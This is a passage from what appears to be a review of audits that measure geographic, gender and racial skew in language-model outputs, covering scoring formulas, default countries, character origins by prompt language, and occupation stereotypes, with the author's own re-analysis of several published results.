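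In simulations that draw 30 texts at random from an equal split, total variation reaches 0.20 only about 4% of the time, so chance can't explain a real score of 0.40. Zheng and colleagues ruled out chance this way, running 20,000 simulations for each model. The median simulated score was about 0.03, which is small compared with their models' real scores but would be large compared with a real score of 0.05.

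The simulation only accounts for random variation in the draws. It can't detect a bad baseline or a classifier that mislabels characters. It also treats the texts as independent, so an auditor who pools different prompts has to account for the similarity between texts from the same prompt.

### Scoring countries

An audit of geographic skew has nearly 200 categories, most of them rare, whereas an audit of gender usually has two or three. About half the members of the UN each have roughly 0.1% of the world's population or less. If a model matched world population exactly, 1,000 stories would include about one story or none from each of these countries. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) separates the resulting error into two parts: the error in the shares of categories that appear in the sample, which are each at least 1/n for a sample of size n, and the missing probability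 of categories that don't appear. In 1,000 stories, a country's measured share is either zero or at least 0.1%, so a small country's share is nearly always wrong.

Ratios make small countries easier to see. A per-capita ratio divides a country's share of the stories by its share of the population, so a ratio of 1 is a match and 5 means five times as many stories per person. But a single story can produce an enormous ratio for a very small country, as one story in 1,000 set in Tuvalu would give it a ratio of about 800. An auditor can avoid such results by reporting ratios only for countries with an expected count of at least five. Plotting the ratios on a logarithmic scale makes 5 and 1/5 equally far from 1.

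Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, avoided zero counts by reading the models' probabilities directly. They gave models prompts such as "I live in" and calculated the probability of each of 127 country names. Their baseline was each country's share of English speakers. As *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) points out, this implies that a country with 10% of the speakers should get 10% of the probability. GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers, so Canada got more than 30 times as much probability per speaker.

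A country belongs to what Schwöbel and colleagues call the erasure set if its baseline share, b, is more than three times its model share, m. They then measure the total amount of erasure by adding up one term for each country in the set:

erasure = Σ b × log(b / m)

This sum is the part of KL(baseline ‖ model) that comes from badly underpredicted countries. The paper sets the threshold at 3 because that brings the sum close to the full KL divergence, not because a threefold shortfall marks the start of harm. It notes that the threshold would be 1.25 under an American employment guideline, which applies to selection rates below 80% of the highest group's rate.

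Schwöbel and colleagues preferred this formula to total variation because they wanted to take small countries into account. But the formula multiplies each term by the country's baseline share, so small countries still add little to the total. With natural logarithms, a country that falls from 6% to 1% adds 0.108, while one that falls from 0.01% to 0.001% adds only 0.0002, although its relative loss is greater. The number of countries in the erasure set is more useful for small countries, because each one counts once whatever its population.

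Grouping countries into regions solves the problem of sparse data. Africa has about 19% of the world's people, so 1,000 stories from a model that matches population shares should include about 190 set there, and even a moderate shortfall would be clear. But a region can match its baseline even if nearly all of its stories are set in one country. Merging categories never increases total variation, KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, and usually lowers them, so scores for regions and scores for countries are not comparable. The auditor should choose the regions before looking at the results, and report the most common country in each region and its share of that region's stories.

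### What to report

An audit report should always state:

- the prompts, model version and sampling settings
- how many texts the model produced, how many were readable for the attribute, and the raw count for each category, so that readers can apply another baseline
- the baseline, with its source, year, categories and any grouping
- the exact formula, including the base of the logarithm, the order of the two distributions for KL, and any constant added to the counts
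- the signed gap for each occupation or place, and the weights behind any average
- the share of the commonest category in the outputs and in the baseline
- a margin of error, and the score a perfectly matching model would get with the same number of texts
- for a regression, the centering point and the values of the intercept and slope that would mean a match

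## Where stories and examples are set when no place is named

The simplest way to find a model's default country is to ask it to name one. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the prompt "Name a country, please." 200 times at a temperature of 0.3, and the answer was Japan 168 times. With "Please name a country.", the most common answer was Canada, at 104 of 200. No third country appeared until they raised the temperature to 1.0, when the answer was occasionally Brazil.

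Models from the same company can default to different countries. GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 queries, while GPT-5 named it in only four and mostly named Japan. Janowicz and colleagues doubt that these defaults are simply the most common countries in the training data, because that wouldn't readily explain why a trivial rewording changes the answer.

The low temperature accounts for much of that change, though. Only two countries appeared in the answers, and Japan's share fell from 84% with the first wording to 48% with the second. If a single token decides the answer, the temperature formula implies that at temperature 1 Japan would get about 62% of the two countries' combined probability with the first wording and 49% with the second. The rewording would then lower Japan's share by about 13 points instead of 36.

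Janowicz and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of a default by how far the temperature has to rise before another answer appears reasonably often:

ds(C) ∝ min{T > 0 : p(i) > δ for some i ≠ c*}

Here C is the category (countries, for example), c* is the default, p(i) is the share of answers that name i at temperature T, and δ is a cutoff the auditor chooses. Suppose the cutoff is 5% and there are only two possible answers. If the default has a probability of 80% at temperature 1, the other answer reaches the cutoff at a temperature of about 0.47. If the default has a probability of 99% at temperature 1, the other answer reaches it at about 1.56.

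They offer the formula as an idea for future studies, but it works poorly when there are many alternatives. If a model names one country 60% of the time and 40 others 1% of the time each, no alternative can reach 5%, because even an equal split among 41 countries gives each 2.4%. This default would count as unbreakable under the formula, although 40% of answers already name another country. The formula also doesn't work for models whose temperature setting has no effect. The share of the most common answer at the product's normal settings is easier to measure and interpret.

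### Zoos, wetlands and cities

The United States is missing from the country answers but prominent when models are asked for other kinds of place. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026), which Janowicz co-wrote, collected examples of 297 geographic categories from 11 models. According to Janowicz and colleagues' summary, all 11 models consistently chose the San Diego Zoo for a zoo, ten chose the Everglades for a wetland, and eight mostly chose Paris for a city. Across all categories, the examples leaned toward the United States and the West.

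The repetition matters when many people use the answers for quizzes, textbook examples or travel ideas, because they will all get the same places. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) studied six models and found that the places that dominated their output were not equally prominent in the real world, so fame may explain only some of the defaults.

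Newer models are not reliably more varied. That study found that less advanced models could produce more geographically diverse text than the best ones of the time. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work and reports the same pattern for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors. It measures diversity by the effective number of places, which is about 1.6 countries for GPT-5.1's results of Japan 168 times and Canada 32 times.

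Models also have defaults for what counts as a typical city. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, gave ten models anonymous statistical profiles of real cities and asked how typical each one was. The models rated Philadelphia and San Antonio as the most typical, followed by Vienna. They favored European and North American cities, but this preference shrank considerably after the researchers adjusted for size, density and level of development. Much of it is therefore a preference for large, developed cities.

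### Where the characters in stories come from

How a model names a zoo may not predict how it writes a story, which is a much longer task. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of stories with geographic labels, about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words, written by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as being retired, and one of 36 situations, such as a family dinner or a car accident. Three language models then labeled the character's other traits, including region of origin.

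The table shows the percentage of main characters from each region, pooled over all 23 models and excluding characters whose origin was unknown or outside the categories. It combines some neighboring regions and omits Central Asia and Oceania, which each had between 1.2% and 1.7% of characters in every language. The last row gives approximate shares of the world's population for comparison.

| Prompt language | Latin America | North America | Europe | Sub-Saharan Africa | North Africa and Middle East | South Asia | East and Southeast Asia |
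|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Spanish | 66.7 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Portuguese | 79.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| French | 11.5 | 8.5 | 31.1 | 10.1 | 28.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Italian | 11.0 | 3.9 | 59.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Dutch | 12.6 | 2.7 | 46.6 | 3.1 | 24.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Ukrainian | 4.4 | 3.0 | 77.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
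| Arabic | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 72.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Hindi | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 83.6 | 2.9 |
| Chinese | 14.1 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| *World population* | *8* | *5* | *9* | *15* | *7* | *25* | *29* |

More characters in the English stories come from Latin America than from any other region. Latin America's share of the characters is more than four times its share of the world's population, while Europe's is less than half of its population share. Europe also looks underrepresented when compared with where native English speakers live, since about one in six of them are in Britain and Ireland. The Americas as a whole supply 71% of the characters but have 13% of the world's people. Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, and East and Southeast Asia each get roughly a quarter of their population share.

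Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught models to write more often about Americans of Latin American descent. The prompts may also have contributed, because they asked for a story that reveals many details about the character's background and suggested details such as ethnicity, geographic origin and immigration status. One of the situations was applying for food stamps, an American program. The figures therefore reflect what models write when asked for such details more than what they write spontaneously.

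They also describe the characters' origins, which can differ from the setting. A story about a Guatemalan cleaner in Los Angeles counts toward Latin America but takes place in the United States. The first row of the table could look the same even if nearly all the English stories were set in the United States.

The shares for rarely chosen regions overstate how often models choose those regions unprompted. Of the 79 traits that the prompts assigned, 11 were regions of origin, and Le Jeune and colleagues don't report removing the stories written from those prompts. Each region was therefore assigned in about 1.3% of prompts, nearly enough to account for all the characters from Oceania and Central Asia. Subtracting 1.5 points from every region in the English row and rescaling the remainder would give Latin America about 43%, North America 38% and sub-Saharan Africa just over 2%.

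Characters' origins depend heavily on the language of the prompt. In every one of the ten languages except English, the most common origin is a region where many people speak the language. In some of these nine, characters' origins roughly match where the language's speakers live. Spain, for example, has about a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers, and 9.3% of the characters in Spanish stories are European. The match is weaker for French, which is an official language in much of West and Central Africa, yet only 10.1% of the characters in French stories come from sub-Saharan Africa. That is still the highest share for sub-Saharan Africa in any of the ten languages, none of which originated there.

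### Whose laws and phone numbers

A model can also reveal a default country when it answers a factual question whose answer varies by country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 such questions, including ones about the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age, and asked them of 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country.

In the 11 languages other than English, the models gave the US answer 50% of the time on average. A model that picked a country at random from those where the language is spoken would give it 26% of the time, because some countries have the same answer as the US. Indonesia's drinking age, for instance, is also 21. The gap between a model's rate and this random baseline ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

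Some parts of that gap are worse than others. In 6.5% of responses, the US answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American one. In another 8.7%, the answer was valid in the United States and in some of the countries where the language is spoken, but not in others. One example is answering a Spanish question about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. The largest group, 17.5%, gave a correct local answer and added the US one. A Korean speaker who asks for "my international phone code" and gets the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan has a longer answer than necessary, but not a wrong one.

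The scoring treats these additions as bias, so it penalizes models for listing several countries. A model that answered every question with a complete list of countries would score 74 points, the maximum. This affects one of the study's main findings, that models have a stronger US bias after post-training than before. Post-trained models also list more answers, and the increase in answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues reply that when models add a country for comparison, they consistently choose the United States. That may be true, but the metric checks only for US answers, so it can't show whether models add irrelevant mentions of Britain or Japan just as often.

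The US bias also varied by topic, from between 23 and 30 points for questions about government, infrastructure and language to only 7 points for questions about leisure and culture. Stories usually have more to do with how people live than with infrastructure, so the overall figure of 24 points is a poor predictor of where a model will set its fiction.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared countries that share a language. Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than expected in Spanish answers, and Honduras and Bolivia less often. In French, France was overrepresented and Haiti and Mali were underrepresented. The researchers conclude that models favor countries with large populations, but this depends on a baseline that gives each country equal weight. On a scale where 1 means a country appears as often as expected, a tenfold increase in population raised the score by only 0.19. Mexico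 has about 12 times as many people as Honduras, but the fitted line puts its score only about 0.2 higher, so Honduras would be overrepresented relative to Mexico if the baseline were proportional to population.

### News

There is little evidence on news. In *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues sent the prompt "Give me todays news" to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over six days in February 2026, using a VPN to appear to be in 18 countries. The United States was prominent in the 972 responses wherever the user seemed to be. India and Kenya were also mentioned often, while South Korea and the United Kingdom were not.

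These chatbots search the web before they answer, so the result reflects the search engine and that week's events as well as the model. BhanuSree and colleagues didn't compare the responses with the obvious baseline, what newspapers published on the same days. They also scored how local the news was by the average distance between the user and the places mentioned. By this measure, Argentina (0.63) got much less local news than France (0.25), but Argentina is far from most other countries, so the same world news would give it a higher score.

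### When the software supplies the user's location

Many products give the model the user's location so that it can usefully answer questions about things like the weather. Col and Chan tested whether this information also affects requests unrelated to location. They paired each of 100 general requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", with each of 193 countries, which gave 19,300 texts per condition. They put the country in a short user profile above the request, in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model), or in both. They searched the first 500 characters of each response for the user's country.

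| Model | Both | User profile | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.7% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 9.3% | 12.2% |

Without a location, the rate was 0.04% or less for every model. The effect also appeared in fiction, where Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.5% to 21.3% on a separate set of creative-writing prompts when the country appeared in both places. The system prompt's wording may have raised some of these rates, because it told the model to "avoid being generic" and the user's country was the only specific detail it supplied.

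Col and Chan describe Llama's increase from 0.04% to 31.7% as a factor of 793. The raw counts rose from 8 texts to 6,121, a factor of 765, and the difference is due to rounding. Because the first count is so small, chance alone could have put the ratio anywhere from about 390 to 1,770.

The bigger problem is that the 8 texts don't include every text that mentioned a country. Col and Chan searched each text for only one country, so a story set in France counted only if France was the country assigned to it. Even a model that named one country in every text would have scored about 0.5%. Multiplying the 8 matches by 193 suggests that about 8% of the texts mentioned some country, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. Adding a location therefore raised the share of texts that mention a country roughly fourfold, from around 8% to at least 31.7%. The factor of 793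 measures only how much more often a particular user's country appears. That country's share rose by nearly 32 percentage points, which is more informative than either ratio.

In the same results, the row for Llama with the user profile alone is inconsistent. Col and Chan report 1,714 matches in 19,300 texts and a rate of 22.29%, but 1,714 is only 8.9% of 19,300. The count might be wrong, since a rate of 22.29% would require about 4,300 matches, or it might come from a smaller run of about 7,700 texts. The 22.3% in the table above is therefore uncertain. The other rows are consistent, including the one with the 31.7% rate, so this doesn't affect the main finding.

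Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown" and report that this alone raised Llama's rate to between 12 and 72 times the baseline. They conclude that the profile format itself makes the model write about places. But in this condition they counted texts containing the word "unknown", while the baseline counts country names. Because "unknown" is an ordinary English word, they should have compared its rate with how often it appears when there is no profile. Some responses did treat it as a place, with phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown", which shows that the model sometimes copies whatever is in the location field. To show that the format encourages geographic references, they would have needed to count real country names in these texts.

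### When a local setting is a service

Local detail is useful when the right answer depends on where the user is. Someone in Madrid who asks for the emergency number needs 112, but when the prompt doesn't give a location, a model may answer for the US, as Mor-Lan and colleagues found.

A metaphor about time doesn't need to reflect the user's location, but when the profile gave the location as Kiribati, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide in Kiribati. The user hadn't asked for a local metaphor and might not know why it mentioned the islands. Col and Chan accept that localization is often desirable, but point out that an operator may include the location only for logging or safety rules, and the model may use it anyway.

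Fiction is harder to judge. Kenyan novelists probably set far more than a third of their books in Kenya, so a rate of 31.7% isn't obviously too high for a Kenyan reader. Local settings could also make a model's stories more representative overall, since the settings would match the distribution of users across countries. But each reader may see a narrower part of the world, and a reader who has moved abroad may get stories set in the wrong country.

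Uneven treatment is easier to criticize. Averaged over the three methods, every model mentioned the user's country most often for users in Oceania and least or second least often for users in Asia. The matching rule may explain part of this gap, because it counts the word "islands" as a mention of the Solomon Islands or the Marshall Islands. An auditor can separate useful local references from skew by sorting the prompts by whether the answer depends on location, then reporting the rate of local references in each group by the user's country.

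## Which gender and race models give to workers

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) was an early comparison between a language model's output and labor statistics. The researchers had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The woman works as a", which state the worker's gender and let the model choose the job. They collected 396,000 completions, many from prompts that also named an ethnicity, a religion or another trait.

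GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men. Eight jobs accounted for half of the women's completions, and 16 for half of the men's. The model described 11% of women as nurses, compared with about 4% of working women in the United States. The five most common jobs covered 41% of the women in the completions but 17% of those in the workforce. For men the figures were 24% and 14%.

Within each job, however, GPT-2's gender balance was close to the workforce's but slightly more even. In jobs where fewer than a quarter of real workers are women, GPT-2's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points higher than the real share. In jobs where more than three quarters are women, it was 6.5 points lower on average.

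This comparison could not detect an overall excess of men. Kirk and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts about men and women, then rescaled the results to the makeup of the real workforce, which fixed the total share of women at its real value. Chen and colleagues later left the gender to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and 82% of its main characters were men.

DeepMind also tested which gender Gopher and its smaller relatives give to workers. It gave the models openings such as "The nurse was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. Bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Changing "was" to "is" changed how bias varied with size, and the measured bias was much smaller when the researchers counted only the words "male" and "female" instead of a long list of gendered words.

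### More women, in much the same order

By 2024 the skew had changed direction. Chen and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, to write the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations. They requested the main character's full name but did not mention gender. They collected 75 stories per occupation from each model and inferred gender from the names, a method that agreed with hand labels 98.8% of the time in a sample of 3,000.

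Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters. In the median occupation, every model made fewer than 20% of the characters men, while men hold 47% of the jobs in the median occupation in US labor statistics. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men were in only five. Lawyers were mostly women in the stories, although the actual profession is close to evenly split. Averaged over all occupations, Gemma 2 2B came closest to the workforce figures, with a share of men 14 points lower, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was furthest, at 29 points lower.

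The order of the occupations changed much less. Kendall's tau between the models' shares and labor statistics ranged from 0.34 to 0.66, so, ignoring ties, the models put 67% to 83% of occupation pairs in the same order as the workforce. A model could therefore write far too many female engineers and still have a higher share of men among its engineers than among its nurses.

All ten models correlated more strongly with a 2003 set of human ratings of how male or female each job seems than with the labor statistics. Tau for the ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow people's stereotypes more closely than the real workforce. The agreement across models supports this conclusion, but the comparison may favor the ratings. For example, the ratings cover "writer" and "author" separately, while the labor statistics have one figure for both, so a model's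 ordering of such pairs can't improve its match with the labor statistics. The published significance tests also show only that each correlation is above zero, not that the correlation with the ratings is higher.

### One gender per job

Van der Linden and colleagues used forms, with fields for gender and ethnicity, instead of stories. They report more than 1.5 million profiles in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, although their sample sizes for each occupation add up to about 1.27 million.

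Most models gave nearly everyone in a job the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini. Gender varies much more among real workers in these jobs. Its average entropy was 0.66 bits in the labor statistics, compared with 0.15 for Mistral and 0.45 for Gemini, the most varied of the four models.

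The models usually gave workers the gender that is the majority in their occupation. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were overwhelmingly men. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the minority in the workforce. In 20 of those 27 reversals, women were the majority in the profiles. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini had ten reversals, the most of any model. In its profiles, women were 85% of software developers, compared with 20% in the workforce, and 78% of engineers, compared with 15%.

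Pay in the profiles hardly differed by gender. The median gap was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini, while in the occupations with usable figures, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. These comparisons cover only 11 to 24 occupations per model, partly because in many jobs the model produced no women or no men.

### Too many women or too few?

The paper gives conflicting figures for women. On a simple average across occupations, the models modestly overrepresent them, but in a regression on the pooled data, women are 6.1 points below their workforce share. In separate regressions for each model, women are about 7 to 11 points above that share for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, and 7.6 points below it for Gemini.

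One reason is that the regression figures describe the median occupation, which is about 36% women, rather than an average across occupations. A model can fall below the workforce share of women at that median and still exceed it on average.

The more important reason is that the published figures come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that look like outliers. Most of the reversals add women, so giving them less weight lowers the curve. The paper's appendix also has ordinary regressions for each model, which do not reduce the weight of outliers. The table converts their coefficients to percentage points and adds a 95% interval for each.

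| Model | Published shift for women | Shift in the ordinary regression | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | +11 | 0 to +22 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | +10 | −5 to +27 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | +10 | −5 to +26 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | +1 | −9 to +13 |

Gemini's deficit of women disappears in the ordinary regression. The pooled figure of −6.1 probably has the same cause as that deficit. It can't be an average of the four models' shifts, which would be +4.8, but the appendix has no ordinary regression for the pooled data to confirm the cause.

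The figure of −6.1 is therefore weak evidence that these models write too few women. A modest excess of women fits the results better, although all four intervals include zero or come very close to it.

### Why the excess is larger in stories

Chen and colleagues found a much larger excess of women than van der Linden and colleagues did. The two audits have no model in common, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

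The audits' prompts also differ in whether they ask for gender. A form does, while a story with a named character leaves it open. Zheng and colleagues found that asking for gender can change the share of women by more than 20 points, but the direction depends on the model. The difference in prompts could therefore explain the whole difference between the audits' results, or it could have made that difference smaller.

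The share of workers that a model makes women also depends on the list of occupations. Suppose a model made every worker a woman in jobs that are more than 37% women, the point where GPT-4's curve crosses 50%, and a man in all other jobs. The median occupation in van der Linden and colleagues' list is close to that point, so about half of the workers would be women. The median occupation in Chen and colleagues' list is 53% women, so the same model would make well over half of the workers women. The list can't explain all of the excess over the workforce share, however, because that share is also higher in Chen and colleagues' list.

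Running the same models with both prompts and both lists would distinguish between these explanations. The audits agree that, in the generated text, women predominate in many jobs that are fairly balanced in reality, while men still predominate in a small group of mostly manual jobs.

### Race on a form

The errors were larger for race. Averaged over the four models and all occupations, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the labor statistics and the share of Black workers was 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. The next table compares these averages with the pooled regression, which describes an occupation where the group's share of the workforce is at its median. The shares in the two middle columns were calculated from the published coefficients and shifts.

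| Group | Average gap | Workforce share at the median | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | 79% | 47% |
| Black | −9 points | 11% | 0.3% |
| Hispanic | +17 points | 18% | 28% |
| Asian | +12 points | 4% | 8% |

White workers have the largest gap in percentage points, but Black workers lose the largest proportion of their share. Black workers are almost absent from a typical occupation and are common in only a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

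Part of the White shortfall comes from a difference in how workers are counted. US labor statistics count a Hispanic worker who is also White in both groups, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of workers more than one label. As a result, the four average gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero. Most of the double counting involves Hispanic workers. If nearly all of the 11 points come from counting them as White too, the shortfall on comparable categories would be about 20 points, which is still large but about a third smaller than the published figure.

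The average for Asian workers is misleading in a different way. It is high because some models made nearly everyone in a few professions Asian. The Asian share of biologists in Mistral's profiles was 87 points above the labor statistics, and the Asian share of librarians in DeepSeek's was 82 points above. But in a typical occupation, the regressions put the Asian share 3 to 4 points below that of the workforce for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek. Asian workers may therefore be underrepresented in jobs such as bus driver or electrician, although Van der Linden and colleagues describe them as generally overrepresented across models.

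Housekeepers are the clearest case of a stereotype that all four models exaggerate. About half of American housekeepers are Hispanic, but nearly all of the models' housekeepers were, a difference of roughly 48 points. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic, even though it had the most racial variety overall. Its average entropy for race was 1.26 bits, close to the workforce's 1.32, but its mix of races was different. In a typical occupation, its share of White workers was 44 points below the workforce's, the largest gap of any model.

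### Race in a story

When prompts don't specify race, the result for White characters is the opposite. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues analyzed 500,000 outputs from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts asked for stories of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work or in relationships, such as "an American doctor who works an overtime shift at the ICU". They didn't specify race, gender or sexual orientation, and the researchers estimated characters' race from their first names.

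Between 71% and 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and setting. In the workplace stories, the median White share across the models was 1.34 times the share in the US census. Every other group was underrepresented. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders were the least underrepresented, at 0.66 times their population share, while Middle Eastern and North African people appeared at 0.22 times theirs.

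Part of the contradiction comes from the choice of baseline. In the census, non-Hispanic White people are about 58% of US residents. The labor statistics also count White Hispanic workers as White, and by that count the median occupation is 79% White. If a model made 78% of its workers White, their share would be a third too high compared with the census figure but about right compared with the labor statistics.

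The studies also differ in what the models wrote, which was stories in one and profiles with a field for ethnicity in the other. Both tested GPT-4, though not necessarily the same version. Judging by names, at least 71% of the characters in its stories were White, while the regression for its profiles gives 55% in a typical occupation. A field for ethnicity may lead a model to choose minority groups more often than it would in an ordinary story. Inferring race from names probably adds to the difference, because it misses many Black characters. The profile figures therefore can't show that White characters have become rare in generated fiction.

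Shieh and colleagues also tested what happens when a story needs someone in a weaker position. Half of their prompts had two characters with unequal power, such as a software developer who mentors a new employee or a doctor who treats a patient. They calculated a subordination ratio for each group:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

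In the workplace stories, the ratio was 0.69 for White men and 3.75 for Asian women. Counts for individual names show the same pattern. John was the dominant character 9,659 times and the subordinate one 2,872 times. Maria was dominant 333 times and subordinate 4,087 times, and Priya was subordinate 490 times and never dominant. Adding a weaker character therefore adds minority characters, but mostly as the people who need help. Many of these characters are patients or clients, so the ratios don't describe workers alone.

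The paper's main claim is that models are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minority characters. The largest ratios come from names strongly associated with one group. For Asian women in Claude 2.0's workplace stories, the ratio based on such names was 352. A name that never appears in the dominant role can produce a very large ratio from a modest number of stories. The ratio of 3.75 is a better guide to how often Asian women as a whole appear in the weaker role.

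The gender split in these stories was closer to the census. Across the three settings, women appeared at 1.07 times their population share. Fewer than 0.5% of characters were non-binary for almost every model and setting, about a tenth of their share in the comparison data.

### Other countries and languages

Nearly all of these comparisons use American workers as the baseline. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, tested whether the pattern changes with the user's location. They asked GPT-3.5 for "day in the life" stories about nine professions, using separate accounts and a VPN to appear to be in Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh. Across the four countries, 90% of the nurses were women and 95% of the construction workers were men. Men made up 60% of the characters in the stories for Canada and 43% in those for India.

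That difference is weak evidence that location has an effect. Each profession had only ten stories per country, 360 in total. Allowing for the professions' different gender balances, gaps between countries as large as these would arise by chance about 7% of the time. In the most striking result, all ten civil engineers were men for India but only four of ten were for Germany, and such extremes are easy to find among so many small groups. The researchers also assigned every story to one gender, based partly on descriptive language, so some labels may reflect the coders' own expectations.

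Language may affect the gender that models give to workers more than location does. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but favor men when they write media in local languages. The baseline is a survey of people's perceptions in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For household tasks, the survey results had a correlation of 0.94 with outside statistics across eight comparisons, which suggests that the respondents described their societies fairly well.

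A preference for men in local languages is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found in English. It is consistent with the bilingual test by Zheng and colleagues, in which a DeepSeek model generated fewer women in Chinese than in English. The large excess of women may therefore be partly specific to English, and an audit in English can't show how a model writes in other languages.

Grammar makes these comparisons harder. Hindi has no separate words for "he" and "she", but many verb forms show the subject's gender, so a Hindi story can reveal a character's gender without a pronoun or a name. In Spanish, the masculine form of a job title can refer to a man or to someone whose gender is unknown, so an auditor who counts every masculine title as a man will overstate the share of men.

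There is still little evidence on which gender models choose in such languages. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) covers 23,400 texts in the two languages, written by six models about 50 occupations, but the prompts specified a man or a woman for all except 600. Those 600 texts are one per occupation, model and language, too few to estimate the gender balance of any single job.

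### Old models and newer ones

Many of the models in these audits are now old. GPT-2 is from 2019, all five models in the 500,000-text study are from 2023 or earlier, and most of Chen and colleagues' ten are from 2024. Three of van der Linden and colleagues' four models are more recent, but providers have already withdrawn some of the tested versions.

The shift away from writing mostly men has persisted in newer models. When Zheng and colleagues left gender unspecified, women made up at least 57% of the nurses, engineers and chief executives combined for each of the six 2026 models. An equal mix of US workers in those three jobs would be about 45% women. The comparison is rough because the prompts covered four countries, but all six results are well above the US figure. Women were also overrepresented among the American chief executives discussed earlier, although men hold most of those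 jobs.

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, tested how strongly gender and ethnicity are tied to occupation in successive models. They collected 10,000 profiles from each of 12 models and calculated Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of profiles, k and r are the numbers of categories in the two variables, and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if the variables, such as gender and occupation, were unrelated. V is 0 if every occupation has the same gender mix, and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. Cao and colleagues rescaled V to make scores comparable across tables of different sizes. They call a rescaled score above 1 "very high", but the association can still be far from complete. For a table with three degrees of freedom,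 a V of 0.29 reaches that level.

| Model | Gender and occupation | Ethnicity and occupation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 1.07 | 1.37 |

The association between ethnicity and occupation weakened until GPT-4o and then became stronger than before. GPT-5 showed the strongest association of all 12 models. Model size did not consistently explain the differences, since GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored lower than GPT-5 on both measures.

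These scores come from a prompt that asked for 20 "diverse" profiles at a time, so a model could balance each list in a way that separate requests would not allow. The measure also ignores the direction of a skew, so a model that made every nurse a man and every engineer a woman would score as high as one that did the reverse. GPT-5's high score therefore shows that it gives different ethnic groups different jobs, but not whether Black workers are still missing from most occupations, as they were in GPT-4's profiles.

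## How people and places are portrayed once the prompt names them

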